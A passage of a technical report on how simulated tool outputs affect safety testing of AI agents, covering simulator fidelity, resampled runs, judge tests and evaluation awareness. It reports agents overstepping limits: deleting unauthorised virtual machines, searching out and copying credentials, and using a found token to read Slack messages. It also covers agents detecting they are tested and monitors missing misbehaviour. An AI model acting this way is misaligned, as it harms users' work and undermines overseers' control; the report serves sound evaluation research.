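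Models also overrode facts they had been given. The state supplied for one call listed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek answered that the task was already complete, Gemini that it depended on unfinished work, and MiniMax that it did not exist. The real tool marked the task as completed. In another case, four models rejected three valid wildlife observations. DeepSeek called them duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart, and the other three models objected to valid latitudes.

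The scoring is strict because it counts a wrong timestamp as an error, even though no model can know the exact second at which a program will run. For GPT-5.4, 202 of the 250 calls with three or more changes ended in a wrong state, and 28% of those 202 involved a value that the tool sets only at run time. Counting all of these as correct would raise its score on the 250 calls from 19% to about 42% at most, so unpredictable values explain only part of the failure.

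Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this task. It predicted the correct state for 45.3% of the 400 calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. Its advantage was on calls with one to four changes, but it was right on only 2% of calls with five.

Some tests of language-model simulators report much higher accuracy, but they measure something easier. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared its simulator with programmed tools from ACEBench, a benchmark of tool use, and the responses matched in 151 of 161 calls. One match paired "Cabin upgraded to Business Class. Price difference of 1800 yuan has been charged" with "Cabin change successful. Price difference paid: 1800", a pair that would fail an exact comparison. The test checked what the tool reported, not the whole database afterwards. The two results are consistent, because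 a language model can often write an acceptable response to a call without working out everything the call changed.

### Clean outputs, missing failures and wrong formats

Real tools produce cluttered output. In the payment example, `run_tests()` might return forty results mixed in with warnings about an outdated library and leftover debugging messages. A simulator is likely to return only "40 passed in 2.31s". That makes the agent's job easier, because it doesn't have to find the important line and its context window fills up more slowly. The simulator may also leave out a warning that would have been the first sign of the next problem.

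Failures can disappear in the same way. When the agent calls `query_bank(card="c_117")`, the real service would hang for 30 seconds and then return "504 Gateway Timeout", but the simulator immediately returns a complete record. Or the agent runs `git push origin main` to publish its changes. The real server would refuse because the owner has protected that branch, but the simulator reports success, so an agent that would have switched off the protection has no reason to do so.

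All the models in the EnvSimBench tests except Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced the exact error message on 80–95% of the calls that should fail. But they had the tool's source code, which specifies when the tool must refuse a call. The code doesn't show other causes of failure, such as a network fault or a branch rule set on the server.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually predicted the right error but wrote it in the wrong format. When a lookup found no such security, the real tool returned the structured record `{'success': False, 'error': 'Security not found'}`, while Claude wrote only "Security not found". On all the failing calls, Claude correctly predicted that the state would not change, but its output matched the real one only 15% of the time. A person would understand either version of the error, but a script that reads the `success` field would crash on Claude's. A coding agent has a similar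 problem if a simulator returns "Error: tests failed" where Python would have printed the file and line number of the fault.

A simulator can return a well-formed error that differs from the one the real tool would return. Suppose a call has both an expired login and a missing argument. The real tool may check the login first and return an error about that, while the simulator returns one about the argument. Castellani and colleagues attribute most of their ten mismatches to such differences in the order of checks. The agent usually fixes the two problems in the other order, so many of these errors probably do little harm.

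### Silent faults in programmed tools

A hand-written program keeps its own database, which prevents most lost writes, but it can still return misleading outputs. For *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) built a sandbox that imitated a small Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contact records. The agent had to email quarterly results to eligible clients while a manager pressed it to reach more people. During pilot runs, Voroshilov found four faults, none of which produced an error message.

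- When the agent used query syntax that the program did not recognise, the program returned an empty list. An agent that had asked a reasonable question concluded that nobody matched.
- The program ignored misspelled field names. A search for `marketing_consnt = "yes"` would return the whole database, and the agent would believe that everyone on the list had agreed to receive marketing.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, so an agent that had looked up the wrong client could not notice its mistake.
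- The program stored records in the order in which it had generated them, with the most compliant contacts first. When the agent widened its search, it got the first fifty and could not reach ineligible people even if it tried.

The misspelling fault could make a careful agent look reckless, whereas the storage order made every agent look safe because it completely suppressed the behaviour the study was meant to measure. After the repairs, an agent with a vague job description contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. Voroshilov found the storage problem by searching the sandbox for anything that might be preventing the agent from misbehaving, not through a failing test. He invalidated six pilot runs and discarded 45 more, then wrote a script of fifteen checks to run before any further data collection.

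A similar fault appeared in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), in which agents negotiated work assignments on behalf of employees in a simulated office, using a calendar and a copy of the messaging service Slack. If an agent requested a single day by giving the same start and end date, the calendar tool returned an empty day. An empty day is a normal result, so the agent had little reason to check again. It treated its employee as free and proposed a meeting at the wrong time. The researchers dropped eight of 140 runs in one experiment for this reason.

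### Frozen clocks and placeholder names

Other defects matter mainly because they show the agent that it is being tested. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. In early runs, the agents wrote in their reports that it was a simulation and mentioned what had made them think so.

The timestamps were one sign that the plant was simulated. Two consecutive sensor readings had the same timestamp, and the timestamps counted up from zero instead of giving a date. On the first shift the equipment readings were all zero because the plant had never run, and one agent remarked that the simulation "has not ticked". The crew members had placeholder names. Another agent recognised the underlying simulator, BioSim, from its sensor names and style of reporting. The simulation also had bugs, such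 as crew members who briefly vanished from their compartments and displayed units that did not match the controls.

Habdank ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agent took over, used calendar dates and made the clock advance slightly with every tool call. He also replaced the placeholder names with the names of living astronauts and gave the sensors realistic equipment names. After these changes, the word "simulation" or a related word appeared in only three of the reports from 672 episodes, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of those three.

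In its recorded reasoning, however, Grok 4.7 used such a word during the first six shifts in 54 of 72 episodes, compared with 11 of 140 for Grok 4.6. In 52 of those 54, the word first appeared on the first shift, when the agent was surveying the plant. The count is crude, since an agent may also talk about simulation when it treats the plant as a modelled system. But the early timing suggests that the premise of a language model running a moon base may have been enough to make the agent think of a simulation, in which case better sensor readings would not help.

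Taraz and colleagues also report that the agents in their much more ordinary office setting often remarked in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. Such remarks don't prove that a tool output was at fault. The same paper cites a UK AI Security Institute report on agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation while acting on the real internet.

### How errors add up over a run

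A low error rate per call can still spoil most long runs. Suppose each simulated output has an independent 1% chance of containing a telling error, meaning one that could reveal to the agent that the tool is not real. The chance of at least one such error in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − 0.01)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each simulated call independently has a 1% chance of containing a telling error, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 10 calls, 63% over 100 and 87% over 200. In half of 200-call runs, the first such error comes within 69 calls, so most of the run follows it. To keep the chance of a telling error in 200 calls down to 5%, the simulator could make only about one in 3,900 calls.

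The errors described above are unlikely to be independent. A simulator may make more errors on one user's project than on another's because it has less information about the first. Suppose half of all runs have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per call. The average is still 1%, but only 49% of 200-call runs contain an error. In the extreme case, 1% of runs have an error at every call and the rest have none, so only 1% of runs contain any error. A tester who checks calls at random would measure a 1% error rate in all three cases, and would have to check whole runs to find out how many are affected.

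Errors can also cause further errors. Once a simulator has invented a configuration file, it must either stick to the invention or contradict itself. If a simulator makes an error on 1% of calls in runs that have been correct so far, 87% of 200-call runs will contain at least one error. Those runs will contain more errors than they would if the rate stayed at 1%. Single-step tests such as EnvSimBench start every call from a correct state, so they measure how often a simulator makes its first mistake but not how badly the run goes afterwards.

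Many errors are harmless, such as a wrong timestamp in a log that the agent never opens. If only one in ten errors revealed the simulation, the rate of such errors would be 0.1% per call, and the chance of at least one in 200 calls would be 18%.

An error can also affect the agent's behaviour without revealing the test. The missing warning in bank.yaml looks normal, but it removes the situation in which the agent might have misbehaved. A crew member with a placeholder name, by contrast, may expose the simulation while leaving all the agent's options open. A tester needs to count these two kinds of error separately, and errors like the missing warning are harder to find because nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

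## Using a language model to simulate tools in resampled runs

Many of these faults come from missing information, and the main change since the early tool simulators is that testers supply more of it. ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in 2024, supplied very little. It gives a language model a specification of each tool, which covers its name, its arguments and what it returns. When the agent calls a tool, the model writes an output based on the specification and the run so far. Nobody has to program the tool, so a tester can test an agent on a bank account or door locks before anyone has built a sandbox for them. In an adversarial variant, the model chooses outputs that make a mistake by the agent more likely. If the agent has to pay a bill, for example, the simulator might return two payees with almost the same name.

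In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a survey of 40 benchmarks, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) cite ToolEmu's findings that even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases and that human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be real-world risks. The remaining 31.2% could be due to unrealistic tool outputs or to grading errors, since ToolEmu also uses a language model to decide what counts as a failure.

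That accuracy is good enough for finding problems, because a person can read the flagged runs and discard the false alarms. It is much less useful for forecasting, because the reviewers' figure covers only failures that appeared and doesn't show how many the simulator prevented by returning something harmless.

Testers still simulate everything when they have no real run to draw on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes such a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Language models wrote every tool output in a series of invented cybersecurity exercises, and Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation.

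### Four aids for the simulator

Resampling gives the tester a record of real tool responses in the same situation, which ToolEmu lacked. Williams and colleagues build on the earlier work by having GPT-5.4 write the tool outputs and giving it four aids.

The original trajectory records the older model's work on the same request. The simulator can return the recorded output if the candidate repeats a call, or adapt one if the call is similar. Williams and colleagues note that the trajectory helps less when the candidate takes a substantially different path.

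A container, an isolated environment on a computer, holds the code as it was at the time of the conversation. The code comes from the matching commit, a snapshot of the project saved by version control. The container also holds untracked files, which were in the project folder but not in version control. Developers often keep access keys and local settings in such files, so the container can restore a key file or a warning comment that a simulator would never have generated. If a command needs no network or other outside system, the simulator can run it in the container and return the real result. Williams and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for other tasks that depend on files.

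A searchable database of tool calls and outputs from other conversations gives the simulator examples of what a particular tool's output usually looks like, including the layout of its error messages. These examples should prevent many of the formatting errors described earlier, but they don't include the bank's record for this particular card.

Finally, the simulator has read-only access to network services and connectors, which link an agent to accounts such as a calendar or a messaging service. The candidate sends its calls only to the simulator, which can look something up in these services and then write what the call would probably have returned.

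### One coding run

Suppose the candidate takes over the payment job from the older model. In the original run, the older model read payments.py, ran the tests and asked the bank about card c_117. The bank's service timed out once, then returned an error code. The table shows one sensible way for the simulator to handle the candidate's calls, though Williams and colleagues don't prescribe an order for consulting the aids.

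| Candidate's call | Did the older model make it? | Best evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file("payments.py")` | Yes | Container | The real file |
| `read_file("config/bank.yaml")` | No | Container | The real file, including the warning about the live account |
| `run_tests()` | Yes | Container | A real report: 3 of 40 fail |
| `query_bank(card="c_117")` | Yes | Original trajectory | The same timeout, then the same error code |
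| `query_bank(card="c_204")` | No, but a similar one | Original trajectory and database | An invented record in the right format |
| `read_log("payment-server")` | No | Database, perhaps read-only access | A mostly invented log |
| Edit payments.py, then `run_tests()` | Only with a different edit | Container | A real report on the candidate's own edit |
| `restart_service("payment-server")` | No | None that shows the effect | An invented confirmation |

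The container solves the worst problem with recordings because when the candidate makes its own edit and runs the tests, the results are for its own code rather than the older model's. For this to work, the container has to take precedence over the original trajectory. Suppose the older model edited payments.py and then read it again. If the candidate reads the file without having edited it, a simulator that copies the recorded output would show the candidate a change it never made.

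The server log is harder to simulate because the older model never opened it and it isn't in the codebase. The simulator can copy the format of similar logs in the database and take the error code and the time of the timeout from the original trajectory. It has to make up everything else, including any unrelated fault that would have caught the candidate's attention.

The original trajectory can also bias what the simulator makes up. Suppose the older model blamed the rejected cards on an expired certificate. Because the simulator has seen no other explanation, it may well write a log full of certificate errors. This log is helpful and probably close to the truth if the older model was right, but if it was wrong, the candidate sees false evidence for the wrong answer. A more capable candidate would then appear to make the same mistake, even though it would have found the real cause on the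 real server.

Read-only access has a different weakness because it returns current data. If the bank fixed the fault last week, a query today will show that the card works, even though the user in the prefix says it doesn't. The simulator has to detect the conflict and infer what the service would have returned at the time. The time gap hardly matters for technical documentation, but it could change the whole task for an account balance or a list of running jobs.

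### Why the simulator should reproduce failures

Williams and colleagues want to forecast misbehaviour, and an agent's response to a broken tool is an important part of that. This is a reason to preserve the timeout, although it had nothing to do with the older model's abilities. After a timeout, the candidate might try again, tell the user that the bank is unavailable, or make up an error code and carry on. If the simulator always returns a clean record, the candidate never faces that choice. A tester who only wanted to know whether the candidate could fix payments.py might reasonably omit the timeout.

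OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes two incidents from real use inside the company that show how this can happen. In the first, a user had authorised the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find their names where it searched, so it substituted three other machines without asking, killed their active processes and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might have been lost. In the second, a remote job couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the pipeline running, but had not authorised it to find credentials and move them between machines.

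In both cases the misbehaviour followed an unhelpful tool output. A simulator that returned the expected answer would have listed the three machines or let the job read its files, and a grader would have found nothing wrong with the run.

However, the original trajectory contains only the failures that the older model ran into. If the candidate calls a service that the older model never used, the simulator has to decide whether the call fails and how long any failure lasts. For example, an outage between 10:00 and 10:05 affects any call made in those five minutes, but the trajectory shows only that one call failed. If the candidate makes the call earlier in the run, returning the same timeout may be wrong.

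### The judge test

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on traffic from OpenAI employees using Codex, because a new model can do harm inside the company before any customer has access to it, and because long coding runs are especially hard to simulate. They uniformly sampled about 120,000 trajectories from the part of this traffic for which they had the full state of the code.

GPT-5.4 produced the original runs. GPT-5.5 continued them from the last user message, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared the real and simulated versions of the agent's final turn and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulation used no aids, and in 49.5% when it used all four.

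Each aid the researchers tested appeared to raise the win rate on its own, and the gains appeared to add up. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes an earlier version of the simulator that had only two of these aids, the codebase and the original trajectory. The real run won 52.5% of comparisons against it, so the simulated run won 47.5%. This suggests these two aids account for most of the improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts may have changed between the two experiments and the earlier one also used prefixes from a pre-final version of GPT-5.5.

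The 49.5% win rate applies to the whole system, and a language model may have invented only a small part of what the judge read. When an agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, the container can supply most of the outputs, and repeated calls can return recorded ones. The result is therefore good evidence that a simulator with these aids can produce convincing coding runs, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.4 can invent a convincing server log. Williams and colleagues could distinguish these two abilities by reporting the win rate for runs with many invented outputs.

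The choice of sample supports the same conclusion, because every run had recoverable code and so the container was always available. An agent that works mainly in email, cloud dashboards and customer databases would give the simulator much less to execute. The four aids might still help there, but 49.5% is not a good estimate of how well they would do.

Another difficulty is how the researchers prepared the test. They used agents to improve the prompts of the simulator and the judge over eight iterations, alternating between raising the simulator's win rate and making the judge better at catching it. This is more demanding than tuning the simulator against a fixed judge, because the judge can be improved to catch whatever fooled it before. But the final win rate depends partly on when the researchers stopped. If they improved the simulator last, its prompt may exploit weaknesses in the judge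 that a ninth iteration would have corrected. Testing with a new judge and new trajectories would give a fairer result.

GPT-5.4 was also both the simulator and the judge. If it is wrong about how a particular bank formats its errors, it will write them that way and then judge them realistic, which would raise the win rate. Differences in style between GPT-5.4's real runs and GPT-5.5's simulated ones could lower it. Without a judge from another developer, or human engineers who know the tools, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

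### Misbehaviour rates in real and simulated runs

Williams and colleagues also checked misbehaviour rates by having GPT-5.4 resample its own internal coding runs with simulated tools. They describe the simulated rates in the tracked categories as similar to the real ones. OpenAI is slightly more cautious in its plain-language account, where it describes them as "just about, within error bars". In the simulated runs, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

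How much this agreement means depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a grader finds 12 cases in 120,000 real runs and 12 in as many simulated ones. The counts are identical, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the true rates runs from 1/*f* to *f*, where

*f* = exp(1.96 × √(1/12 + 1/12)) ≈ 2.2.

The simulator could therefore be off by a factor of two without anyone noticing. With 1,200 cases in each set, *f* falls to about 1.08, and agreement would be strong evidence. Twelve in 120,000, or 0.01%, is a realistic rate for serious misbehaviour. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI put the rate of its second-highest severity level at 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

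The same-model comparison is also an easy test for this simulator. When GPT-5.4 continues its own run, it will probably repeat many of the calls in the original trajectory, and the simulator can copy the recorded answers. A new model will repeat fewer. The judge test partly addresses this weakness, because it had GPT-5.5 continue runs by GPT-5.4, but it doesn't measure misbehaviour.

A developer can avoid some of this problem by running the old and new models from the same prefixes with the same simulator, and forecasting only the change between them. If the simulator multiplies both models' rates by the same factor *k*, then

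*k r*<sub>new</sub> / *k r*<sub>old</sub> = *r*<sub>new</sub> / *r*<sub>old</sub>,

and the error cancels. It doesn't cancel if the factor differs between models. Suppose both models misbehave in 100 of every 100,000 real runs. The new model leaves the recorded path more often and so meets fewer reproduced failures. If the simulation shows 90 cases for the old model and 60 for the new one, the new model appears to be a third better when it is no better at all.

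### Later models

OpenAI has used this paired method for its next two major models. The table compares the judge tests from the paper and the three system cards.

| Candidate | Evidence for the simulator | Judge | Win rate of simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (system card) | Original trajectory and codebase | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (paper) | All four aids | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% |
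| GPT-5.6 Sol | All four aids | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reconstructed workspace; no full list of aids | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% |

The win rate fell when a newer model became the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol may be better at spotting simulated outputs, in which case the earlier 49.5% partly reflected GPT-5.4's limits. But the candidates and the traffic also changed, so we can't tell from the cards why the rate fell. The 42% rate is still far above the 11.6% for the simulator without aids, but it shows that a current model can sometimes detect differences between simulated and real runs.

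The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence so far that simulated tools can predict a change in behaviour. OpenAI resampled internal coding runs with GPT-5.5 and Sol, and graded the results on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5 in simulation, and monitoring of its real use inside the company showed increases of similar size.

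This check is stronger than the same-model comparison because it tested a forecast about a new model. However, some of the prefixes came from a pre-final version of Sol, so the original trajectories for those runs recorded the choices of a very similar model, and the simulator's task was not entirely new. OpenAI also describes the match only in general terms, so it is hard to judge how close it was.

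For Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 internal coding tasks with recoverable conversations and workspaces. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because this split would be about 3.8 standard deviations from an even one if the two models were equally likely to be flagged and the flags were independent. Astra was also flagged less often at the two levels below, on 13.62% of tasks compared with 19.46% for Sol, but it searched for credentials more often.

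The main reason for doubt is evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues planned to measure how easily a model could recognise the simulated coding runs as tests, but they give no rate in their text. In the Astra results, the agent's own reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. Astra's rate was nearly 13 times that of the original traffic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the candidate can't tell simulated runs from real use.

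OpenAI points out that the comparison with real traffic is flawed, because several models produced the original runs and Astra may be more inclined to talk about tests than they were. OpenAI therefore considers the 42.6% win rate more informative about evaluation awareness. This is not very convincing, because the judge was Sol, and Astra may notice things that Sol misses. The judge also had a real run to compare with and could have picked it for reasons that would never make an agent suspicious. A better comparison would be Astra's rate of remarks about tests in its own real coding work, measured with the same monitor.

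OpenAI also repeated the severity comparison on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol, so the improvement doesn't come only from runs where Astra's reasoning mentioned a test, though unspoken awareness could still contribute. More reassuringly, a second monitor flagged reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight at almost identical rates in simulated and real traffic.

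The comparison also depends on OpenAI's monitor, which judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning. Other tests in the same system card found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. This is probably a bigger concern for deception than for deleting data or bypassing access controls, which also leave a trace in the tool calls.

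### Actions on outside systems

Read-only access helps least with the most serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud storage, disabling monitoring or uploading credentials. These actions all change something outside the codebase. The simulator can inspect the outside system beforehand, but it can't carry out the action to check the result.

This matters less for a simple count of serious actions, because a monitor can flag an attempt to delete a storage folder whether or not the folder disappears. But it can affect what the agent does next. Suppose the agent in the virtual-machine incident had been running in a simulation. It sends the deletion command, and the simulator confirms it. The agent then asks for a list of the machines, and the simulator checks the real service, where all of them are still running. Unless the simulator removes the deleted machines from the list, the agent sees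 a failed deletion and may try again with a more forceful command, so a grader would see an escalation that the simulator had caused.

The simulator could avoid this by keeping a list of the candidate's writes and applying them to everything it reads. Language models did badly at this task in the EnvSimBench tests. A coding run can be convincing without the exact match those tests required, but if it includes several outside writes, the simulator could leave out any one of them.

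Tool outputs before the action matter just as much, because they can create the opportunity to misbehave. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the settings of a running service, found a secret token in the tool output and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking for permission. If the simulator had left the token out of the settings, Astra could not have misused it. If real services rarely expose tokens this way, the simulation would produce too many such cases.

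A flag like this shows fairly clearly what Astra may do when it finds a usable token. To estimate how often this would happen in real use, OpenAI would also need to know how often the simulated settings contain tokens that the real ones don't, and vice versa.

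## Recorded, executed and programmed tool outputs

Testers can take a tool's output, such as the contents of a service's settings, from a recording, a sandbox or a hand-written program instead of having a language model guess it. Each of these sources is exact only under certain conditions, and testers often use a language model to generate the outputs it can't supply.

### When a recording is exact

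A recorded output is exact only for an identical call in an identical state, and replay software can easily check whether the call is identical. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system for replaying agent runs. The system stores each tool output under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments, which is a short code computed from them. If a new call has the same name and hash, the system gives the agent the stored output.

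Checking the state is much harder, because `get_order(8841)` has the same name and hash before and after a refund. The tester could return the stored outputs in their original order, but this works only if the candidate issues the refund at the same point as the older model.

Even repeating every call doesn't guarantee the same state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took 71 failed runs of a GPT-4o agent in AppWorld, a programmed set of apps that includes email, a phone and a music service. They reran the agent's recorded code, unchanged, in a fresh copy of AppWorld. They counted a run as reproduced if the printed outputs, database changes and test results matched the original in both of two attempts. With the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs were reproduced. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 were.

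Most of the 29 failures under the declared settings were minor. In 25 of them, the output first differed in the text giving a login token's expiry time. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the code, 24 of those 25 runs ended with the right database and test results, and the other produced no usable result. The remaining four failures printed the right text throughout but ended with different phone data. An engineer studying a bug could ignore a changed expiry time, but an agent reads that text and may act on it.

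In one run, the replay passed every check but was still wrong. The original agent had logged in 20 times and received the same token each time. The replay under the declared settings produced 20 different tokens, but the program printed only the first, so the outputs matched. Liu and Lu then added a few lines of code that logged out with the newest token and used the first one to read data and create a playlist. Both requests succeeded in this replay because the first token was still valid. They failed in the replay with resets, which reproduced the single shared token, because the logout had cancelled it. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens outside the database, so comparing databases could not have revealed the problem.

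This is a single case in an old version of AppWorld, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. But it matters for resampling, because a hidden difference in state can affect the candidate's new calls even if everything before them matched.

### Adding a test to a real history

Recordings have no gaps as long as the agent cannot change the recorded part. LURE, a method aimed at evaluation awareness, uses this by replaying a real agentic trajectory, with its original messages and tool outputs, and then appending the test request. When the agent reads the request, its context is already full of real files, errors and dead ends that would be hard to invent.

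The weak point is where the added request meets the real history. Suppose the history contains 60 steps of work on the payment bug, and its user writes short, impatient messages about rejected cards. The tester then adds a polite paragraph asking the agent to delete the audit logs before Friday's inspection. Nothing in the history mentions an inspection, the writing style has changed, and the request raises an obvious question of conduct. A capable agent could recognise the test from that one message, however realistic the 60 steps are.

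A tester can make the join between the real history and the added request less obvious by choosing a history that leads naturally to the request, or by writing the request in the user's style. To check the result, the tester could show a judge the history with each of two endings, the added request and the message the user really sent next, and ask which is real. This would test the join directly, whereas the long real section would raise a realism rating of the whole transcript.

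As in an automated audit, the failure rate does not predict how often the agent would fail in real use, because the tester chose the request. The agent will also make new calls after the request, perhaps to list the logs or check who owns them, and the original recording may not contain responses to those calls.

### Calls that nobody recorded

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a protocol for comparing repeated runs, points out that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent makes calls that are not in the recording. The tester needs a rule for handling those calls.

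One option is to stop the run at the first event that differs from the recording, as the strict mode in *The Log is the Agent* does by raising an error. This prevents false outputs, but it discards the runs in which the candidate behaves differently from the older model. A misbehaviour rate based on the remaining runs would mostly reflect the older model's behaviour.

Another option is to return an error. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents working on 121 live tool servers and turned the recordings into tasks for other models. A model can make the recorded calls in a different order, and its arguments only have to be close to the recorded ones. But a call with no recorded counterpart returns an error, so a genuinely new solution counts as a failure. Kamiński and colleagues accept this because it gives every model the same environment, whereas scores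 on live servers would depend on the day of the test.

That choice is reasonable for ranking abilities but risky for a safety test. In the payment example, the candidate requests the server log, which exists, but gets an error because the older model never opened it. The candidate may then look for another way to get access, such as a stored administrator password. Since tool failures can lead to misbehaviour, the gap in the recording could cause the behaviour that the grader flags.

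### A cache with a model behind it

A tester can also combine sources. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It was an attempt to repair ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of public online services. When the team tested those services, only 44.4% of calls still worked. Some services had disappeared and others now required authorisation, so scores from different months were no longer comparable.

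The replacement server first looks for each call in a cache of about 165,000 outputs. If the call isn't there, the server tries the real service. If that fails too, GPT-4 Turbo writes an output based on the service's documentation and up to five real examples. The server saves the output, real or invented, so that the next identical call gets the same output.

The hit rate, the share of calls that the cache could answer, depended on which agents had filled the cache. It was about 97% for four older agents whose earlier runs were in the cache, and 76% to 91% for four newer ones. If calls were independent, only about 6% of 10-call runs would use the cache alone at a 76% hit rate. The cache's contents mattered more than its size. An earlier version with 92% as many entries had hit rates of only about 35%, probably because it lacked calls from similar runs on the same tasks.

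The 2024 paper also reports a test in which three people compared real and simulated outputs from 70 services. The participants could not reliably tell the two apart, and tended to find the simulated outputs more realistic. The researchers did not require correct values, and considered a reasonable temperature good enough for a weather service. In this report's terms, they aimed for indistinguishability rather than output fidelity. That may be enough to test whether an agent can use a weather service, but not whether it reports the weather honestly when the true value matters.

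The cache also does not track changes in state, so it works for looking up a film or a postcode but could return a bank account's old balance after every transfer. Saving invented outputs makes this worse, because every later agent then receives the same plausible guess.

### Simulators trained on real calls

The team then trained a simulator on real outputs. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) called thousands of public services and recorded their responses. They added some synthetic examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses from more than 7,000 services. For nearly half of the pairs, they included an explanation by OpenAI's o1-preview of how the service might have produced its response.

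The researchers compared outputs using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, here on a scale from 0 to 100. For services in the training data, the trained simulator, MirrorAPI, scored between 74 and 86, while no untrained model scored above 17. For successful calls to services it had never seen, MirrorAPI scored 36, compared with 19 for o1-preview, the best untrained model. Training therefore helps most when the tester already has records from the same service.

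On those successful calls to new services, a GPT-4o judge rated o1-preview's outputs higher than MirrorAPI's for following the documentation and the request (7.7 against 6.9 out of 10), but o1-preview's outputs resembled the real ones less. Documentation often leaves out how a service really behaves, and a simulator can learn that only from real outputs.

The researchers also had several agents attempt 158 tasks with real services, with MirrorAPI and with a GPT-4o simulator. The agents' success rates with MirrorAPI closely matched those with the real services, but their rates with the GPT-4o simulator were much lower. This is direct evidence of predictive fidelity, although for task success rather than misbehaviour, and only on tasks where all the real services were working.

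MirrorAPI receives the current request and the documentation but no earlier calls, so its responses can't take into account an earlier action such as a refund. It also rarely simulates outages. The researchers removed failures caused by unavailable services from the training data and kept about 10,000 caused by incorrect arguments. In a later experiment with a version of MirrorAPI, agents that could backtrack and try another approach after a failure had a smaller advantage than expected. The researchers suggest this was because fewer tools failed. If they are right, the low number of failures affected the comparison between agents as well as the difficulty of the tasks.

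### Tools rebuilt as code

A program with its own database can keep track of a refund, but someone has to find out how the real tool behaves and write the program. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work for personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, an office suite with chat and calendars. These tools need a private account, so testers can't simply share a live version.

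The researchers set up test accounts and wrote valid calls for each tool by hand. They ran these calls on the real service and recorded the responses. A language model then altered the calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field, using the wrong type of value, exceeding a limit or combining contradictory arguments. The researchers ran the altered calls on the real service too, and a second model removed those that failed for unrelated reasons. The recordings therefore show how each tool rejects bad calls, which its documentation may not explain.

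A language model then used these recordings to write a Python program for each tool. The user's data form a tree, in which a user has calendars and each calendar contains events. The program takes the current data *C* and a call *x*, and returns updated data and an output *y*:

*f*: (*C*<sub>current</sub>, *x*) → (*C*<sub>new</sub>, *y*).

If an agent creates a meeting, the program adds it to the tree, and a later call can find it. The model has to invent things only once, when it writes the code, instead of at every call. A mistake in the code will therefore recur in every run, but the tester only has to find and fix it once.

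To measure fidelity, Wang and colleagues tested all 14 Lark tools on 50 recorded interactions with the real service, half of which had succeeded and half failed. A simulator would fail unfairly if a recorded call mentioned a user who didn't exist in its data, so for each recording they worked out what state the real service must have been in before the call and loaded that state into the simulator. They then sent the simulator the recorded arguments and compared its response with the recorded one. The baseline was a simulator that relied only on the tools' documentation.

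| Measure | Tools rebuilt as code | Documentation only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the real tool on success or failure | 47 of 50 (94%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Accepted a call that the real tool rejected | 1 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Rejected a call that the real tool accepted | 2 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| BLEU similarity, from 0 to 1 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| METEOR similarity, which also matches word stems and synonyms | 0.87 | 0.32 |

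The baseline rejected more than half of the valid calls because it enforced rules that Lark doesn't have. It also returned generic error messages where Lark has specific codes. A language model judged whether each response counted as a success, because a real server sometimes reports success even when its detailed response contains an error code.

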